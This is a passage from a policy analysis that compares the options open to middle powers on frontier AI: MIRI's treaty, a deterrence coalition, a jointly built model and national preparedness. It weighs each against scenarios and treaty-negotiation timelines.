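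Poorer countries that joined would get technical help and access to monitored computing for beneficial uses. A member that wanted to leave would have to help disable its large chip clusters over 12 months, and would still face penalties if it then pursued superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary*, if other methods failed, states could carry out "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" against facilities developing superintelligence.

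This argument supports partial membership only when the holdouts have little compute, because MIRI expects the members to include both superpowers and the countries that make advanced chips. The argument does not show that seventy smaller states could succeed without the superpowers, which hold the two largest stocks of chips.

Even a few weak holdouts might be too many. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how members could treat outsiders, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The NPT can tolerate a few such failures. By MIRI's reasoning, a single unsafe superintelligence could kill everyone, so its treaty would have to work much better than the NPT has.

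The political obstacle is even larger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to adopt such an agreement and that it would give up the American lead in AI. Singer (2026) objects in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* that Washington and Beijing still disagree about which dangers from AI matter most and have no common approach to them. But Singer also warns against cooperating only on what both governments can accept today, because the resulting rules could soon be obsolete.

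MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals have often joined forces against a more urgent threat, as Britain and the Soviet Union did in 1941. It presents this as a better model than deterrence, because some governments and companies may want to win the race too badly for threats to stop them. However, that alliance formed only after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union. This summer's AI accidents led the United States and China to agree on a channel for incident warnings, but both would have to be far more afraid to agree to halt training.

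Smaller states would have limited influence over this treaty. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could use their role in making chips to bargain for a place on the council. Most others could prepare for the treaty by testing inspection methods or drafting definitions, and then wait.

### Building a frontier model together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), whose 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, proposes that middle powers train their own frontier models. It argues that countries without such models must either adopt American or Chinese AI, whose suppliers can cut them off or take their data, or go without and risk their economies and armed forces falling behind.

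Supporters of pooling argue that countries should share resources because training a model costs the same however many people use it. They suggest a few central laboratories, to which countries would contribute money, chips, researchers or data in return for access. Their main precedents are CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey repeated the case in *Access is Not Safety* after Washington's cut-off of June 2026, suggesting that Sweden could supply low-carbon electricity and skilled researchers while other members supplied more of the chips.

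The Blueprint projected in 2025 that the most expensive training run of 2028 would cost $6.6 billion, and its computer cluster about $21 billion. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, puts the cost of a serious attempt at about $500 billion over four years. The estimates differ so much partly because the lower ones cover a single run and a single cluster, while Leicht's covers an entire company and measures to keep voters' support. Chips and data centres account for $275–300 billion of Leicht's estimate, and staff for $65 billion. Another $80 billion would go on the measures for voters, such as electricity subsidies and regional payments, which Leicht describes as "effectively a package of bribes".

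Leicht estimates that the project would need about three million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. The Blueprint counted on five very large European data centres, with at least 100,000 chips each, by 2027. Even if they were finished on time, they would supply only about a sixth of the chips in Leicht's estimate. The European Commission did not open the tender for such centres until July 2026. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note that Europe has roughly a tenth of American AI compute and will probably remain far behind through 2030. Compute and energy are becoming easier to share because new methods let data centres in different countries work on one training run, but nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising methods on the largest models.

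The figures on talent are more encouraging. According to the Blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States or China. But this count includes people who have moved to American laboratories and would have to be persuaded to leave. Leicht expects pay of $5–8 million a year for each senior researcher.

Washington could stop the project by refusing to let Nvidia sell it chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would respond to a block on sales by withholding lithography machines and other inputs that Nvidia's suppliers need. This threat is more credible than one meant to stop American AI development, because the United States could end the dispute by letting an American company sell its products. But members would still risk tariffs or the loss of intelligence sharing. Leicht thinks Britain, Japan and South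 Korea might prefer a separate deal with Washington, leaving the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely founders.

A joint model might also make the race more dangerous by adding another competitor. The Blueprint expresses hope that the coalition's members would put safety before profit and that other developers would follow in order to attract researchers. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey are more cautious. They say a partnership would not favour safety by default, because its backers would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars to reach the frontier and would be under pressure not to fall behind again.

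Leicht concludes that in practice none of this will happen, since no treasury will risk so much on a project without a clear way to earn the money back. Leicht also argues that a project that was only slightly behind would not help much, because if Washington restricted the best models, second-best ones would not preserve anyone's independence. The Blueprint, however, says that even a project that fell short would leave its members with better data, more skilled researchers and useful infrastructure. In a response in the newsletter *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls Leicht's essay the best on the subject but worries that it could become an argument for doing nothing.

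### Putting national interests first

Leicht's preferred alternative is meant for safety advocates as well as governments. Leicht argues that campaigns to constrain American AI from abroad fail and also do harm. In this view, they expose American advocates of safety rules to the charge of importing European regulation, and they make ministers in middle powers distrust a movement that asks them to use their scarce influence over Washington for the whole world's benefit.

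Leicht wants these advocates to help governments prepare for AI that they cannot control. Criminals may attack rich middle powers early because their defences are weak. Economic losses could also be harder to repair there. The United States can tax the companies that profit when AI replaces its workers, but if American AI replaces workers in Portugal, much of the profit goes abroad, where the Portuguese government cannot easily tax it. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

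Under a related plan from Forethought, a research group, democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would help the United States stay ahead of China in return for continued access to AI and new military technology. Forethought admits that it would be hard to hold Washington to the deal. The plan could also speed up the race, since it depends on helping one competitor win.

Better defences would not give a country any say in how a foreign company trains its next model. Leicht's approach would therefore fail the fourth test even if everything went well, because it does not reduce the danger from training itself. Leicht replies that middle powers might recover some influence over AI development once they were stronger, but that could take longer than they have.

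Leicht may also underestimate what smaller states have already done. Promises made in Seoul in 2024 led several American companies to publish safety policies, at almost no cost to the hosts. The EU has sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for information, though it has not yet forced either to change anything expensive. National and global aims also do not always conflict, since a testing institute like Britain's can serve both.

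### Four possible futures

Which plan makes sense depends partly on how the technology develops. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment sort the possibilities by how fast frontier AI advances and by how far the best models stay ahead of cheap or open ones, a gap they call the "frontier premium".

In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. The United States has strong reasons to restrict its best models, so other countries need something it cannot do without, such as a place in the chip supply chain. Rules on AI development would matter most in this world, but Washington would have the least reason to accept them. A joint model would also be most valuable in this world, but hardest to build.

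In "Tiered Access", progress is slower but the gap stays large. Allies would probably have time to negotiate for the better tiers, and a slowly negotiated treaty would be more likely to be in force before the most dangerous systems exist. In "Transform or Die", progress is fast but cheap models keep up with the best ones. Many countries would then have dangerous capabilities, and an agreement between two governments would cover less of the risk each year. Governments would need strong defences and quick economic reform. In "Adopt for Advantage", progress is slow and the gap is small. Leicht and Ball's advice fits this scenario best, because access is easy and countries gain mainly by using AI well.

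Winter-Levy and colleagues advise governments to acquire supply-chain leverage in almost every scenario, since it is most useful in the worst one. They also think the world may move from one scenario to another. Events in 2026 already point to different scenarios. Washington restricted the best American models for 18 days in June, while Chinese companies have continued to release strong models to everyone.

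### What each plan needs from Washington

The table compares the plans on the assumption that each works roughly as its authors intend.

| Plan | Who must join | Leverage | If Washington refuses | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence agreement | States with 20% of world GDP and population | Trade, chip supplies and ultimately force | Members penalise the United States | Slows it if the threats work, but could make the leaders hurry |
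| MIRI treaty | The United States, China and the main chipmaking countries | Control of chips, sanctions | The treaty cannot work | Stops it while enforcement holds |
| Joint frontier model | Probably the EU, Canada and Australia at least | Owning a strong model, and chip inputs to protect the project | The project struggles to buy chips | Probably speeds it up |
| National interests first | No minimum | Factories, data centres and supply chains | Preparation continues, but access stays uncertain | Little direct effect |
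| Helping the United States in return for access | A few technically advanced allies | Their usefulness against China | Allies get little for their help | Speeds it up |

Only the deterrence agreement is designed to limit American development without American consent, and it carries the greatest risk of economic or military conflict. The MIRI treaty avoids that conflict only because it requires the superpowers to agree first.

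### Is there enough time?

Past negotiations took from 14 months to more than a decade. The last column of this table shows when talks that began in December 2026 would end if they took as long as each one.

| Process | Time taken | Same speed from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban, from invitation to signature | 14 months | February 2028 |
| Cluster munitions, from announcement to adoption | 18 months | June 2028 |
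| Nuclear weapons ban, from first conference to adoption | 4 years and 4 months | April 2031 |
| NPT, from Irish proposal to signature | About 10 years | Late 2036 |
| Autonomous weapons, from first meeting until now | 12½ years, without a treaty | Mid-2039, without a treaty |

Forecasts of highly capable AI vary just as widely, partly because they concern different capabilities. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Substantially superhuman AI might follow within months or a few years. The Blueprint reported in November 2025 that many experts expected superhuman general AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

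The 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in late 2023 gave a much later date. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would fully automate every occupation by 2116. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the researchers might answer differently now. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades.

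If the earliest forecasts are right, only a treaty as quick as the two fastest would be signed in time, and both of those went ahead without the main military powers. A treaty as slow as the NPT would come after every date in the shorter forecasts but about ten years before the survey's 2047. The landmine ban took another 15 months to enter into force after it was signed, and MIRI's treaty would then need time to locate chips and train inspectors.

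Great powers can move quickly once their leaders want a deal. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. Governments had been discussing a ban for years, so they had drafts to work from. This is a reason to prepare MIRI's treaty in advance, even if nobody will sign it now. But an AI crisis that frightened both superpowers enough to sign might also do irreversible harm.

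Delay would affect the other plans differently. The deterrence agreement works best early, before either superpower expects to win, but that is when middle powers have the least evidence to justify sanctions. Leicht thinks a joint project could release a frontier model within about two years if all went well, and that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost. A single country can improve its defences or introduce incident reporting without waiting for other countries.

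### Are middle powers too dependent?

Some commentators doubt that any coalition of middle powers could act independently. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), published in The Straits Times, the columnist Gideon Rachman warns that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. A country that relies on another for soldiers, markets and AI models has little room to regulate that country's companies. Tewari (2026), in *Middle Powers In The Fourth Industrial Era*, similarly argues that middle powers criticise an order run by great powers but cannot reshape it.

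Independence would also be expensive. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research centre, asks whether rich middle powers would accept the trade deals needed to reduce their dependence, given how bitterly Europeans have fought over a deal with South America. Brookings expects no coalition could match American investment in AI, and recommends concentrating on regulated and critical uses, where security and control matter more than price.

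However, countries that depend on the United States can sometimes make rules against its wishes. Canada and Norway relied on American protection when they produced treaties on landmines and cluster munitions that Washington opposed. They could do so because those weapons were marginal to American power, and frontier AI is not. Rachman's argument is therefore most persuasive against plans that would take away the American lead, and weaker against requests that would require the United States to give up less, such as shared incident reports.

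At a meeting in Ottawa in June, a policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, so Canada needed a coalition, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Another participant, who had recently visited California, said that worried employees of leading AI companies wanted middle powers to step in. These employees could provide information that inspectors have no other way to obtain, though they could not make Washington accept a treaty.

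Agreeing on who belongs in a coalition may be harder than settling the question of dependence. *Whose Middle Power Moment?* (2026), from the South African research institute SAIIA, notes that it was unclear whether Carney's January call for middle powers to work together included countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. It warns of "partnerships of misrecognition", in which governments use the same words but expect different things. These three countries cooperate best on specific interests, such as climate finance and processing their own minerals. A European government that wanted their support for AI testing would probably have to offer them computing power or a share in running the tests.
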